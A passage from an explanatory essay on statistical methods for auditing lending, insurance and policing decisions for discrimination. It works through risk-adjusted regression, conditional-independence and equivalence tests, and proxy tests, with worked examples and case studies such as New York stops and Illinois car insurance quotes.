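In the example, every high earner has an estimated 90% chance of repaying and every low earner 70%. Among people with a 90% chance, the lender approves 640 of 800 in group 1 (80%) and 240 of 400 in group 2 (60%). Among those with a 70% chance, it approves 50% and 30%. The gap is 20 percentage points at both levels, so b₁, the gap without a business reason, is −0.20. Income explains part of the raw gap because it predicts repayment, while discount shopping doesn't predict repayment and so explains none of it. In effect, the repayment data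 set the caps that Ayres wanted. Comparing people at the same risk also avoids infra-marginality, which makes average outcomes misleading, but the method still relies on accurate records of who repaid.

In the savings case, where group 2's families have less savings, a risk estimate that includes A is 90% for high earners in group 1 and 70% for those in group 2. No two high earners from different groups then have the same estimate, so the regression has to extrapolate. If the auditor leaves A out, the estimate depends on income and postcode, and the lender passes because it approves everyone in both groups whose estimate is above 80%. Neither version shows that postcode predicts repayment only as a stand-in for A. Risk-adjusted regression measures unjustified gaps, so an auditor who wants to find proxies needs a different test.

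The method also assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay. This may be false if a loan officer bases decisions partly on something noticed in an interview but never recorded. A model uses only the recorded features, but if it always gives the same answer to the same inputs, no refused applicant has the same inputs as an approved one. The auditor must then estimate the refused applicants' risk from approved applicants with similar inputs. Loans made under an older rule, or a small number of randomly approved applications, would provide better evidence.

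### Checking for unmeasured factors

The last step is a sensitivity analysis, in which the auditor works out how wrong the risk estimates would have to be to overturn the result. In their 2019 version, Jung and colleagues imagined a hidden yes-or-no trait. They varied how common it was in each group and how strongly it affected the decision and the outcome, then recorded the smallest and largest gaps this could produce.

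Jung and colleagues later replaced these settings with one number, ε, the most by which true and estimated risk may differ on average:

average of |true risk − estimated risk| ≤ ε

For a given ε, a search algorithm finds the smallest and largest possible gaps, considering only risks that fit what the auditor already knows. For example, if 92% of group 2's borrowers repaid, their average true risk must be 92%. A regulator can understand "our estimates may be off by two points on average" more easily than a set of assumptions about an unobserved trait.

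The single number is also less strict than a limit on the error in each estimate. A few people may have an estimated risk near zero and a true risk near one, and a limit loose enough to allow for them would make almost any gap uncertain.

### New York's police stops

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk a person they stop if they think the person has a weapon. The decision is whether to frisk, and risk is the chance that a frisk would find a weapon. The researchers trained the risk model on frisks from 2008 and 2009, then compared frisk rates among stops from 2010 and 2011.

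Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The 2019 version of the paper reports these gaps as odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of being frisked with those of white people. The odds are the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk, and a ratio of 1 means there is no gap.

| Controls | Black people | Hispanic people |
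|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded features | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The usual controls removed most of the gap, but controlling for risk made it larger than the raw figure. This is because 2.7% of the white people officers stopped had a weapon, compared with 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people, so officers had less reason to frisk the two groups they frisked more. The kitchen-sink regression controlled for "furtive movements" and similar entries on the stop form as if they were good reasons to frisk someone, although they correlate with race and barely predict weapons.

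RAND's *Do NYPD's Pedestrian Stop Data Indicate Racial Bias?*, an earlier analysis of New York stops, matched white and nonwhite pedestrians on more than 25 features of the stop, including the suspected crime, the time and the place. Some racial differences remained, but they were considerably smaller than in the raw data. Matching can't show whether those features were good reasons to frisk someone.

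Jung and colleagues also tested their method on simulated stops, in which the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded features and not on race. At equal risk, the true odds ratios were 1.6 for Black people and 1.7 for Hispanic people. The kitchen-sink regression showed almost no gap, while risk-adjusted regression came close to the true values. This is useful evidence for anyone auditing a model that doesn't receive race, but the simulation favored the method because the risk model included nearly every factor that determined who carried a weapon.

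Real officers see things they don't write down. To decide how strong a hidden trait to allow for, Jung and colleagues deleted 20 recorded reasons for a stop from the simulated data. When they allowed for a trait that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, the range of estimates included the true gaps. Under the same assumption in the real data, officers still frisked Black and Hispanic people more than white people of equal risk.

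The later version is less reassuring about some neighbourhoods. It splits the city's 76 police precincts into three groups by the racial make-up of the people stopped. An average error of 0.7 percentage points in estimated risk might be enough to reverse the gap in the group with the fewest white people among those stopped, though an error that size is large when the average risk is 1.7%. The same error could also mean that the true gap there is about ten times as large as the estimate.

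Location is a debatable control. A department might want more frisks in high-crime areas as a deterrent, which would be a legitimate reason to consider location in addition to individual risk. But relying on location might also be how the department treats one group worse. Jung and colleagues add location as a separate check and warn that each extra control like this can reintroduce included-variable bias. Lenders who care about profit as well as repayment face a similar choice about loan size, because a large loan and a small one with the same risk are worth different amounts.

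In the New York data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the order reversed at high risk. Auditors should therefore plot decision rates against risk for each group before reducing them to one number.

No choice of controls can make up for missing cases. According to the NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023), recorded frisk rates no longer differed significantly between racial groups after a court ordered changes to the department's stops. But officers had not documented every stop. When the analysis accounted for undocumented stops, Black people appeared to be 8 to 14 percentage points more likely than white people and others to be frisked between 2016 and 2019.

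Grossman and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 1.5 million stops across California in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people with the same estimated chance of carrying contraband. They also tested replacing officers' judgement with a rule to search everyone above a set level of risk, and some versions would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps. In a disparate impact case, the risk-adjusted gap in search rates helps show that a practice lacks justification, and a rule like this helps show that a less harmful alternative exists.

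### Mortgage denials

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential data on American mortgage applications to study why lenders deny minority applicants more often. The data included recommendations from government underwriting software, which assesses applicants without information about their race.

Controlling for the software's recommendations explains part of the gap in denials, because the software recommends approval less often for minority applicants, who tend to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to their means. Adding the risk factors that the researchers could observe explains more of the gap, because lenders often set tougher standards than the software does. Bhutta and colleagues report in a 2021 draft that these controls together account for most of the gap, leaving one or two percentage points.

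Omitted-variable bias could explain that remainder, and the researchers can check this using the software's recommendations. The software doesn't receive race, so if its recommendations still differ between groups after the researchers control for everything they can observe, it must be using information that they don't observe and that differs between the groups. Bhutta and colleagues found evidence of such unobserved risk factors and concluded that these factors explain at least some of the last one or two points. In the working-paper version of *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, they say that differential treatment has played a more limited role in recent denials than earlier research suggested.

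This is good evidence about whether lenders treat similar files differently, but weaker evidence about disparate impact, because the controls are the lenders' own criteria. If lenders penalise a low credit score more than its link to default justifies, controlling for the score hides the excess, just as controlling for discount shopping did. To find it, the researchers would have to compare denials among applicants with the same estimated risk of default. Controlling for the software's recommendation can hide the same problem, because the software may also give some features too much weight.

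The data also include only people who applied for a mortgage. The ABA Banking Journal (2022) reports that the researchers acknowledged lenders may unfairly discourage some people from applying. They also warned that discrimination could return if enforcement weakened, because the mortgage records they used are collected partly to deter it.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

Controlling for credit scores doesn't explain why the scores differ between groups. In *Jay S. Kaufman on The Race Variable*, Kaufman points out that an adjusted gap describes a world in which the groups don't differ on the control variable, rather than the one people live in. He argues that choosing what to adjust for is an ethical decision, even when researchers present it as a statistical one.

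*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) offers a way to measure what the controls remove. It divides total discrimination, the gap between equally qualified people from different groups, into two parts. The direct part is the effect of group identity itself, among people whose other characteristics are the same. The systemic part comes from differences in those other characteristics between equally qualified people.

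Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, all of whom would repay a loan. Earlier lenders often turned away people in group 2, so only 50 of its applicants have a long credit history, compared with 80 in group 1.

| | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved |
|---|---|---|
| Long credit history | 90% | 80% |
| Short credit history | 40% | 30% |
| All 100 applicants | 80% | 55% |

Total discrimination is 25 percentage points. Among people with the same credit history, the gap is 10 points, which is the direct part. The other 15 points are systemic, because a long history raises the chance of approval by 50 points and group 2 is 30 points less likely to have one. An auditor who controls for credit history reports only the 10-point gap. If the model doesn't receive A, the direct part is zero and any remaining discrimination is systemic.

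Bohren and colleagues explain that when police discriminate, equally qualified job applicants end up with different criminal records, so an employer who applies the same rule about those records to everyone still produces unequal results. In one of their field experiments, racial discrimination accumulated over several rounds of hiring. In another, differences in the language of recommendation letters for men and women led to systemic discrimination in science and engineering jobs.

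The main objection is about what "equally qualified" means. Jung and colleagues want to compare people by their risk given what the decision-maker could know. They criticise research, including this work by Bohren and colleagues, that compares people by how they would actually turn out. In the example, all 200 applicants would repay, but the lender can't know that. If people with short histories do repay less often on average, a lender that uses its files as well as possible will refuse more of group 2's good borrowers, and risk-adjusted regression will treat those refusals as justified.

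The objection is strong if the audit is meant to decide whether this lender is to blame, but weaker if it is meant to find out who loses access to credit, because the refused applicants would have repaid whether or not the lender could have known. The split also suggests a possible remedy. If rent payment records would identify good borrowers with short credit histories, the lender could collect those records and reduce the systemic part without using A.

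## Testing for dependence on the attribute once allowed features are fixed

If a model computes D from X alone, and A is not in X, D is independent of A given X by construction, as in the postcode example. Writing the model as D = f(X),

P(D = 1 | A = 1, X = x) = P(D = 1 | A = 2, X = x) = f(x)

where f(x) is 1 or 0. If the model also uses a random draw unrelated to group, f(x) becomes a probability and the equality still holds. A kitchen-sink regression will therefore pass even a model that redlines.

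Johndrow and Lum (2017) derive this result in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*. In their data on people released in Broward County, Florida, models that never received race still gave very different predictions of re-arrest for different racial groups. All these models would have passed a test that held all the inputs fixed.

Controlling for all of X is still a useful check on the lender's documentation. If a gap remains, the model may receive A or an undocumented input, staff may be overriding its decisions, or the lender may have changed the model partway through the period.

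To learn anything about the model itself, the auditor must leave some of X out of L. In *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) call the requirement that D be independent of A given L conditional parity. They point out that controlling for a feature also allows decisions to differ by that feature. A woman who compares her pay with that of men in the same position accepts that the firm may pay different positions differently. They call the requirement "vacuous" if L includes proxies for A. Dropping an input from L doesn't help much if the remaining controls closely predict that input, because D then hardly varies among people with the same L.

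### Comparing groups level by level

When L has only a few levels, the auditor can compare approval rates at each one. The lender that penalised discount shoppers approved 640 of 800 high earners in group 1 (80%) and 240 of 400 in group 2 (60%). The standard error, which measures how much a gap would vary between samples, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 800 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.028

so the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap runs from about 14 to 26 points. Among low earners the rates are 50% and 30%, and the interval runs from 12 to 28. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for either gap, so the auditor rejects conditional independence given income.

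With 50 income levels, testing each one separately at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or three false alarms even if the lender treated everyone alike. One remedy is to combine the levels into a single test by dividing each gap by its standard error, squaring the results and adding them up. In the example, the sum is about 50 + 25 = 75, whereas chance alone would give about 2. Squaring prevents a gap against one group at one level from cancelling a gap against the other group at another level.

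Finer levels contain fewer people, so comparisons within them can miss large gaps. With 25 applicants from each group and approval rates near 50%, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is nearly 40 percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes calculating the smallest detectable gap for each group size to identify a "no-power zone" where the data can't reveal unfairness. An auditor should report the smallest detectable gap beside every result of "no significant gap".

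Regression avoids splitting the file, but it needs the right shape for the effect of income. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a high income and nobody else:

| Income | Group 1 applicants | Group 2 applicants | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 40 | 20 | 0% |
| Medium (2) | 20 | 60 | 0% |
| High (3) | 40 | 20 | 100% |

The lender treats the groups identically at every income level, yet approves 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. A regression that codes income as 1, 2 or 3 assumes that each step up adds the same amount to the chance of approval. Average income is 2 in both groups, so the regression still gives a 20-point gap "holding income fixed". Using a separate term for each income level would remove the gap.

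### The generalised covariance measure and kernel tests

With many controls, the auditor rarely knows the right shape in advance. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose a test that uses machine learning to find it. Let A be 1 for group 2 and 0 for group 1.

1. Train a model to predict D from L, and call its prediction d̂(L).
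2. Train another to predict A from L, and call its prediction â(L).
3. For each applicant i, multiply what the two predictions missed: Rᵢ = (Dᵢ − d̂(Lᵢ)) × (Aᵢ − â(Lᵢ)).
4. Compute T = √n × (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R), where n is the number of applicants.

If D is independent of A given L and the predictions are good enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the test rejects independence at the 5% level when T is beyond ±1.96. A negative T means that applicants who are in group 2, but probably wouldn't be based on L, tend to be approved less often than predicted from L. For the lender with the discount shoppers, T is about −8.5 when L is income alone and about zero when L also includes discount shopping.

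The two predictions are good enough if the product of their average squared errors, measured against the true averages of D and A at each L, is much smaller than 1/n. With 10,000 applicants, typical errors well below 10 percentage points in both predictions would meet this condition. Because the condition limits only the product, a very good prediction of A can make up for a mediocre prediction of D.

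Like the regression's b₁, T is an average, so it can be zero when a lender favours group 1 among high earners and group 2 among low earners. Kernel tests address this by comparing pairs of applicants. In a simple version the auditor computes

K = average, over all pairs i and j, of k(Lᵢ, Lⱼ) × Rᵢ × Rⱼ

where the kernel k is close to 1 for two people with similar controls and close to 0 for two people with very different ones. Two high earners both tend to have a negative R, so their product tends to be positive. Two low earners both tend to have a positive R, so their product is positive too. A high earner paired with a low earner tends to give a negative product, but k gives that pair little weight. K is therefore above zero even though the average of R is not.

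More elaborate kernels compare whole distributions. This matters for interest rates or credit limits, because two groups can pay the same average rate while one gets many more very high and very low rates. Ritov and colleagues applied a kernel test to car insurance quotes from nine large companies in California. For Allstate, the p-values were below 0.001, so chance would rarely produce such strong dependence. Ferrara describes a related method, CONDOR, for rankings whose scoring formula the auditor can't see.

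Ritov and colleagues also prove that if a score satisfies conditional parity, so does anything computed from the score alone. If an auditor finds that a credit score satisfies it, then approval decisions based on any cutoff of that score also satisfy it, for the same L. The reverse doesn't hold, because approval rates can match at today's cutoff and differ when the lender moves it.

### Why every test needs assumptions

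Shah and Peters prove that no test of conditional independence can work in general when a control is continuous, such as exact income. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time in every population where D is independent of A given L, then it has at most a 5% chance of detecting dependence in any population where dependence exists. This is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

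The reason is that a continuous control can carry information in digits too distant for a test to detect. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two quantities both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a control. The quantities look strongly related and the control looks irrelevant, but the relation would disappear if someone knew to hold that decimal place fixed. Shah and Peters show that for every population in which two quantities are dependent given the control, the test can't distinguish it from some other population in which they are independent given the control, with the information hidden in distant digits.

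Nobody expects a lender's income field to work this way, so the auditor can make testing possible by assuming that approval rates and group shares change fairly smoothly with income, or at least in a way that the chosen regression can learn. The theorem doesn't apply to controls that take only a few values, because the auditor can run an ordinary test at each value. Sorting income into bands allows this kind of test, but the test then holds only the band fixed, not exact income. If group 2 earns less than group 1 within a band, some of the gap in approval rates in that band is still due to income.

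He et al. studied why the usual tests also fail on data with no such tricks, and traced false alarms to errors in the two regressions. Suppose approvals rise sharply at an income of $50,000 and group 2's share of applicants falls sharply at the same point, but both regressions smooth over the jump. Just above $50,000, more people than predicted are approved and fewer than predicted belong to group 2. Just below it, both errors change sign. Their product R is therefore negative on both sides, so the test finds a gap against group 2 that doesn't exist.

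In one of their simulations, the false-alarm rate was 21% when the same controls drove both the regressions and the dependence being tested for, and 10% when different controls drove each. The test never missed real dependence in the first setting and missed it 8% of the time in the second. If the number of applicants tested grows while the regression errors stay the same size, a false alarm becomes almost certain. Training the regressions on more data helps, but training them on separate data doesn't remove the problem.

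Tests missed dependence for a different reason. In another simulation, the link between the two quantities switched between positive and negative as the control changed, averaging out to zero. The generalised covariance measure could not detect it. A kernel test could, but only if its kernel had a suitable width. A kernel that is too wide mixes regions with opposite links, and one that is too narrow leaves too few similar pairs. To choose the width, He and colleagues suggest maximising the test's chance of detecting dependence. When the regressions had only 200 training examples, this tended to pick out the regressions' errors and raise more false alarms. With 1,000 examples, false alarms stayed under control at every width they tried.

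An auditor should therefore check how well the regressions predict, especially near known cutoffs in the lender's policy, before trusting a rejection. Running both kinds of test also helps. If only the kernel test rejects, plotting approval rates by income for each group should show whether the cause is opposite gaps or a jump that the regressions missed.

### Groups that do not overlap, and averages over levels

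No test can compare the groups at a value of L that occurs in only one of them. In *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues therefore define conditional parity only over values of L that occur in both groups. If postcode is a control and 30% of group 2 live in postcodes with no applicants from group 1, the audit covers at most 70% of group 2, and the lender's treatment of the rest cannot affect the result.

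Regression hides this lack of counterparts by extending its fitted line into the region where one group is absent and reporting a gap anyway. In the generalised covariance measure, people in that region drop out because the allowed features L already reveal their group, so A − â(L) is zero. Adding controls enlarges such regions, so a test with many controls can pass because almost nobody is left to compare. The auditor should state what share of each group had counterparts in the other.

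Even with full overlap, overall approval rates can conceal a gap at every level, as they did for the lender that passed the four-fifths rule. Ghassemi and colleagues give an example in which the overall rates are exactly equal:

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
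| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Men are ahead by 20 points at every income, but most women applying have high incomes and most men have low ones. If applicants with the same income are equally qualified, the lender is discriminating against women.

The gap here is 20 points at every level, so any weighted average is also 20 points. Now suppose men lead by 20 points among high earners, women lead by 20 among low earners, and there is no gap among medium earners. Weighting each level by the share of women who are in it gives men a 10-point advantage (0.6 × 20 − 0.1 × 20), weighting by the share of men gives women a 10-point advantage, and weighting the levels equally gives no gap.

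Ghassemi and colleagues avoid cancellation by averaging the size of the gap at each level, ignoring its direction. The result is 13 or 14 points under all three sets of weights. But random variation also produces gaps, so this average is above zero even for a fair lender, and the auditor has to compare it with what chance would produce. The average also doesn't show which group is worse off, so the auditor still needs the table.

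### What the Berkeley admissions data can show

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women. In 1975, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the decisions by department and found no pattern of discrimination against women. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants. Ritov and colleagues quote the original analysis as finding a "small but statistically significant bias in favor of women" after adjusting for department.

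Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, first assume that nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of department and the admission decision. Under that assumption, if an analyst rejects the independence of admission and sex given department, sex must have affected decisions directly, and the process was unfair. If the analyst doesn't reject it, Bhadane and colleagues call fairness "undecidable", because sex could affect individual decisions without changing the admission rates. For example, half the applicants of each sex might get into a department only if they were men, and the other half only if they were women. Men and women would then be admitted at equal rates, even though sex decided every case.

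The second analysis drops the assumption about unrecorded causes. The statistician William Kruskal had challenged that assumption in the 1970s, pointing out that something like an applicant's state of residence might influence both department and admission. Department would then be a collider, and holding it fixed could create a gap or conceal one.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university, and half of each group have strong technical skills. All the men apply to engineering, but only the 50 skilled women do, and the other women choose history. Engineering admits 60% of skilled men, 20% of unskilled men and 40% of skilled women. It admits 40% of each sex overall, so comparing admission rates within engineering shows no gap. But a skilled woman is 20 percentage points less likely to get in than an equally skilled man. If engineering instead admitted skilled women at the same 60%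 rate as skilled men, it would appear to favour women, because it would admit 60% of the women who applied and only 40% of the men.

When there may be hidden causes of this kind, Bhadane and colleagues replace the conditional-independence test with a weaker condition, the instrumental-variable inequalities. For each department, the test compares the share of all men who both applied there and got in with the same share for women, and keeps the larger. It does the same for those who applied there and were rejected. If sex has no direct effect on admission, the two numbers it keeps can't add up to more than 1. In the example, the numbers for engineering are 0.4 and 0.6, both from the men. They add up to exactly 1, so engineering passes even though it is biased.

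The condition is hard to violate when applicants are spread over many departments, because each department gets only a small share of them. Bhadane and colleagues tested it on Berkeley's six largest departments. They drew a million sets of admission probabilities consistent with the data, and none violated the condition. They conclude that these data can't settle whether Berkeley discriminated, though people usually take the case as reassurance that it didn't.

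An auditor with access to a lender's model can check for confounding more thoroughly than Berkeley's analysts could. The decision D depends only on the model's inputs X, so once L is fixed, a hidden cause can affect D only through inputs that L leaves out. If the model uses an applicant's school but L does not include it, the auditor can test whether school is distorting the comparison. Berkeley's analysts could not do the same for applicants' skills, because nobody had recorded them.

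### Pass, fail or insufficient information

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming there is no gap, and the lender passes unless the data contradict that assumption. A discriminatory lender passes easily when there are few applicants, while a gap of a tenth of a point can be statistically significant when there are millions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes the choice of starting assumption as a choice about the burden of proof. The regulator has to prove a violation if the auditor presumes compliance, and the company has to prove compliance if the auditor presumes a violation.

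Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, favour the second approach and borrow equivalence testing from drug regulation, where a maker of a copied drug must show that it works almost identically to the original. Before seeing the data, the auditor fixes a tolerance, the largest gap that would be acceptable. The auditor then computes a 90% confidence interval for the gap, which amounts to one test at the 5% level against each end of the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points either way, the results could be:

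| Interval for the gap | Does it rule out zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 points | yes | pass |
| −4 to 10 points | no | insufficient information |
| 7 to 12 points | yes | fail |

A significance test would flag the first lender, whose gap is real but small, and clear the second, about which the auditor knows very little. Huang and Hooker's rule requires the second lender to supply more data.

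Small companies would find this test hardest to pass because they have fewer applicants. If approval rates are near 50% and the true gap is 1 point, a lender needs roughly 1,900 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point tolerance. If the true gap is 3 points, it needs about 7,700 from each group, because a gap closer to the limit is harder to distinguish from one that exceeds it. Many lenders would get a result of "insufficient information" for years.

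The better presumption depends on how the result will be used. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops one test for certifying violations, which prioritizes avoiding false accusations, and another for early screening, which prioritizes catching violations. A regulator could use the screening test to choose which lenders to investigate and require the certification test before imposing a penalty.

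Huang and Hooker also show that the usual confidence intervals are wrong for most algorithms. The standard regression formula treats the residuals, the differences between actual and fitted values, as random noise with the same spread for everyone. But a pricing algorithm always quotes the same price for the same profile, so there is no noise. The residuals exist because the auditor's equation is simpler than the algorithm, and they may be much larger in some neighbourhoods than in others. The auditor's estimates are still uncertain because they come from only a sample of profiles, but the standard formula can overstate or understate that uncertainty.

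Their remedy is the HC3 version of the "sandwich" formula, which uses the size of each profile's residual instead of assuming the same spread for every profile. Statistical software already includes it, so auditors have little reason to avoid it.

### Car insurance in Illinois

Huang and Hooker applied these methods to quotes that the news organisation ProPublica had collected from 34 car insurers in 923 Illinois zip codes. Each company gave one quote per zip code for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In the 104 zip codes where at least half the residents were not white, the average premium was $482 a year, 35% higher than the $356 average elsewhere. Average claims costs per insured car were only 12% higher in those zip codes.

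The auditors' L consisted of those claims costs and whether the zip code was in Chicago. Controlling for the zip code itself would have left no gap, because each company's price for this driver depended only on the zip code. To pass, an insurer's interval had to lie within both a gap of at most 5% of the average premium ($18.51) and a ratio of 0.80 to 1.25 between the two groups' premiums.

All 34 insurers failed the test. Premiums were between $34 and $158 a year higher in majority-minority zip codes than in other zip codes with the same claims costs and on the same side of Chicago's boundary. The corrected standard errors were 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, but the correction didn't change the result, because an ordinary significance test also flagged every insurer.

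The tolerance mattered more. Garrison and USAA Casualty, the two companies with the smallest gaps, charged 9% to 10% more in majority-minority zip codes. That is well inside the ratio limit, so they failed only on the dollar limit. On the ratio alone, State Farm's interval would have crossed the limit, giving "insufficient information", while Metropolitan Property and Casualty, which charged 43% more, would still have failed. The finding that all 34 failed therefore depends on the 5% tolerance, and a regulator that used only the four-fifths ratio would have passed some of them.

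The choice of controls may have made the gaps look smaller. ProPublica's *Chicago Area Disparities in Car Insurance Premiums* shows that many insurers charged one price throughout Chicago and less in suburbs with similar risk. Controlling for whether an area is in Chicago leaves that difference out of the measured gap. If risk doesn't justify the difference, the control introduces included-variable bias.

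ProPublica's original investigation, *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, found that some large insurers charged minority neighbourhoods up to 30% more than other areas with similar accident costs. An industry group called the findings flawed, according to Claims Journal's *Report Says Minorities Living in Urban Areas Pay More for Car Insurance* (2017). Two years earlier, an insurers' association had responded to a different study by saying that rates were "color-blind and solely based on risk", as ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* reports. "Color-blind" is a claim about the inputs used to set rates, and it could be true of every one of these companies.

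The more specific objection is that the risk measure may be inaccurate. It averages claims costs over all insurers in the state, and a company's own customers in a zip code may cost it more than the average. The figures also describe all the drivers in a zip code rather than careful teachers with good credit, and they cover 2012 to 2014, while the premiums are from 2017. Errors in a control can leave a price gap even when prices follow true risk exactly.

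This objection is stronger for any single company than for all 34 together. If some insurers have unusually costly customers in minority areas, others must have unusually cheap ones to produce the same average, yet none of the 34 charged those areas less. A fault shared by all the figures, such as costs rising faster in minority areas after 2014, could still explain part of the pattern. Huang and Hooker present the data as an illustration of their method and draw no conclusion about intent, though they flagged 16 of the companies for using the risk measure partly as a stand-in for race. A regulator would need each insurer's own claims records by zip code to settle the matter, and the public data don't include them.

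## Testing whether one feature stands in for the attribute

An auditor can't tell from a gap in approval rates which feature caused it, or whether that feature predicts repayment in its own right. In the savings case, postcode predicted repayment only because it tracked the protected attribute A, while in the factory case it carried real information about jobs. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) provides a framework for distinguishing these cases, based on fitting a model with and without A. The auditor checks how much the weight on the suspect feature, W, changes between the two fits.

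### The coefficient-shift test

Suppose the lender's model uses whether an applicant has a prepaid phone. The auditor has the records of 2,000 past borrowers with the same income, 1,000 from each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prepaid phone | 750 people, 90% repaid | 250 people, 80% repaid | 87.5% repaid |
| Prepaid phone | 250 people, 88% repaid | 750 people, 78% repaid | 80.5% repaid |

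A model that doesn't receive A can learn only from the last column, so it gives a prepaid phone a weight of −0.07. But within each group, prepaid phone users repay only 2 percentage points less often, so a model that receives A gives the phone a weight of −0.02 and membership of group 2 a weight of −0.10. The remaining −0.05 of the first model's phone weight therefore comes from the phone standing in for A.

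The general formula comes from three regressions. Let A be 1 for group 2 and 0 for group 1, and let L stand for the other features:

Y ≈ a + φW + γL

Y ≈ a′ + φ′W + κA + γ′L

A ≈ c + δW + λL

The third equation predicts group from the features, and what it misses is uncorrelated with W and L. Substituting it for A in the second equation therefore gives the first, with a weight on W of φ′ + κδ. So

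φ − φ′ = κ × δ

The shift is the coefficient on A times δ, the association of A with W given the other features. In the example, 75% of phone users belong to group 2, compared with 25% of everyone else, so δ is 0.50 and the shift is −0.10 × 0.50 = −0.05.

Adding A to the regression directly tests whether postcode stands in for A. Postcode's weight doesn't change in the factory case, but it falls to zero in the savings case.

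The coefficient κ reflects whatever differs between the groups that the lender hasn't recorded, such as family savings, so a shift doesn't mean that group membership itself makes people default. If the lender started recording savings, κ would shrink, and less of the phone's apparent effect would come from its link to group membership.

The test covers one feature at a time, so it can miss a combined proxy. In the example with two postcodes and two schools, neither feature had any weight by itself. An auditor can avoid this problem by using the model's whole score as W. In that example, the coefficient on the score would fall from 1 to 0 once the auditor added A to the regression, because the score predicted repayment only by identifying the group. In the phone example, it would fall from 1 to about 0.3.

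### Why the test needs repayment data

An auditor without repayment records might run the same regressions on the model's own scores. For these borrowers the blind model computes

score = 0.875 − 0.07W

Regressing the score on W gives a weight of −0.07. Adding A to the regression leaves that weight unchanged and gives A a coefficient κ of zero, because W already accounts for every score exactly. The shift is therefore zero, even though the model learned most of that weight from A. The same happens with any linear model that doesn't receive A, provided the auditor includes all the model's inputs in the regression.

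If the auditor leaves out some inputs, a shift may appear only because the missing inputs correlate with A. Approvals based on a cutoff can also produce a shift, because a straight-line equation doesn't fit them and its errors may differ between groups.

Colorado's 2023 draft test for life insurers had this weakness. As Huang and Hooker describe it, an insurer would regress its approvals or premium rates on its rating variables, with and without race, and treat any change in a non-traditional variable's coefficient as evidence of possible unfair discrimination. An insurer whose linear formula did not use race could pass no matter how much of its variables' weight came from standing in for race. In 2007, the Federal Trade Commission applied the same logic more informatively by using models of claims costs to study whether credit-based insurance scores were proxies for race.

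### The shift in 34 insurers' prices

Huang and Hooker also ran the test on the Illinois car insurance quotes. W was the logarithm of average claims costs in a zip code, and A was whether most of its residents were not white.

The usual formula for the uncertainty of the shift adds the variances of the two estimated weights, as if they came from separate samples. Both regressions use the same prices, so the two estimates rise and fall together, and their difference varies much less than either one:

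Var(φ̂ − φ̂′) = Var(φ̂) + Var(φ̂′) − 2 Cov(φ̂, φ̂′)

Including the last term reduced the standard errors by 92% on average. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, where the weight on risk shifted by 12.5%, the test statistic rose from 1.34 to 15.73, passing the threshold of 1.645.

| | Insurers, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Significant with the usual formula | 0 |
| Significant with the corrected formula | 34 |
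| Significant, with a shift above 10% of the original weight | 16 |

Huang and Hooker write 17 in two passages, but their full results table supports 16 in one and 34 in the other, which reports the number of newly significant insurers.

The correction matters for anyone using this test, but the results are weak evidence that insurers used risk as a proxy for race. The regressions used prices rather than claims and left out most of the factors insurers use to set prices. Each insurer's shift is its price gap at equal risk, κ, multiplied by δ. Because δ describes the zip codes, it is the same for every insurer, and the published figures imply a value of about 0.09 for each. All 34 insurers charged more in majority-minority zip codes at the same risk, so all 34 were bound to show a shift, and the shifts are not a separate finding from the price gaps.

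The 10% threshold, which Huang and Hooker describe as a researcher's judgement, also produces odd results. It flagged USAA Casualty, which charged about 10% more in majority-minority zip codes, but not State Farm, which charged 25% more. State Farm's prices responded more strongly to risk, so the larger shift in its weight was a smaller share of the original weight. A regulator would need to run the regressions on claims to find out whether an insurer's weights came from standing in for the protected attribute.

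### Four tests, different verdicts

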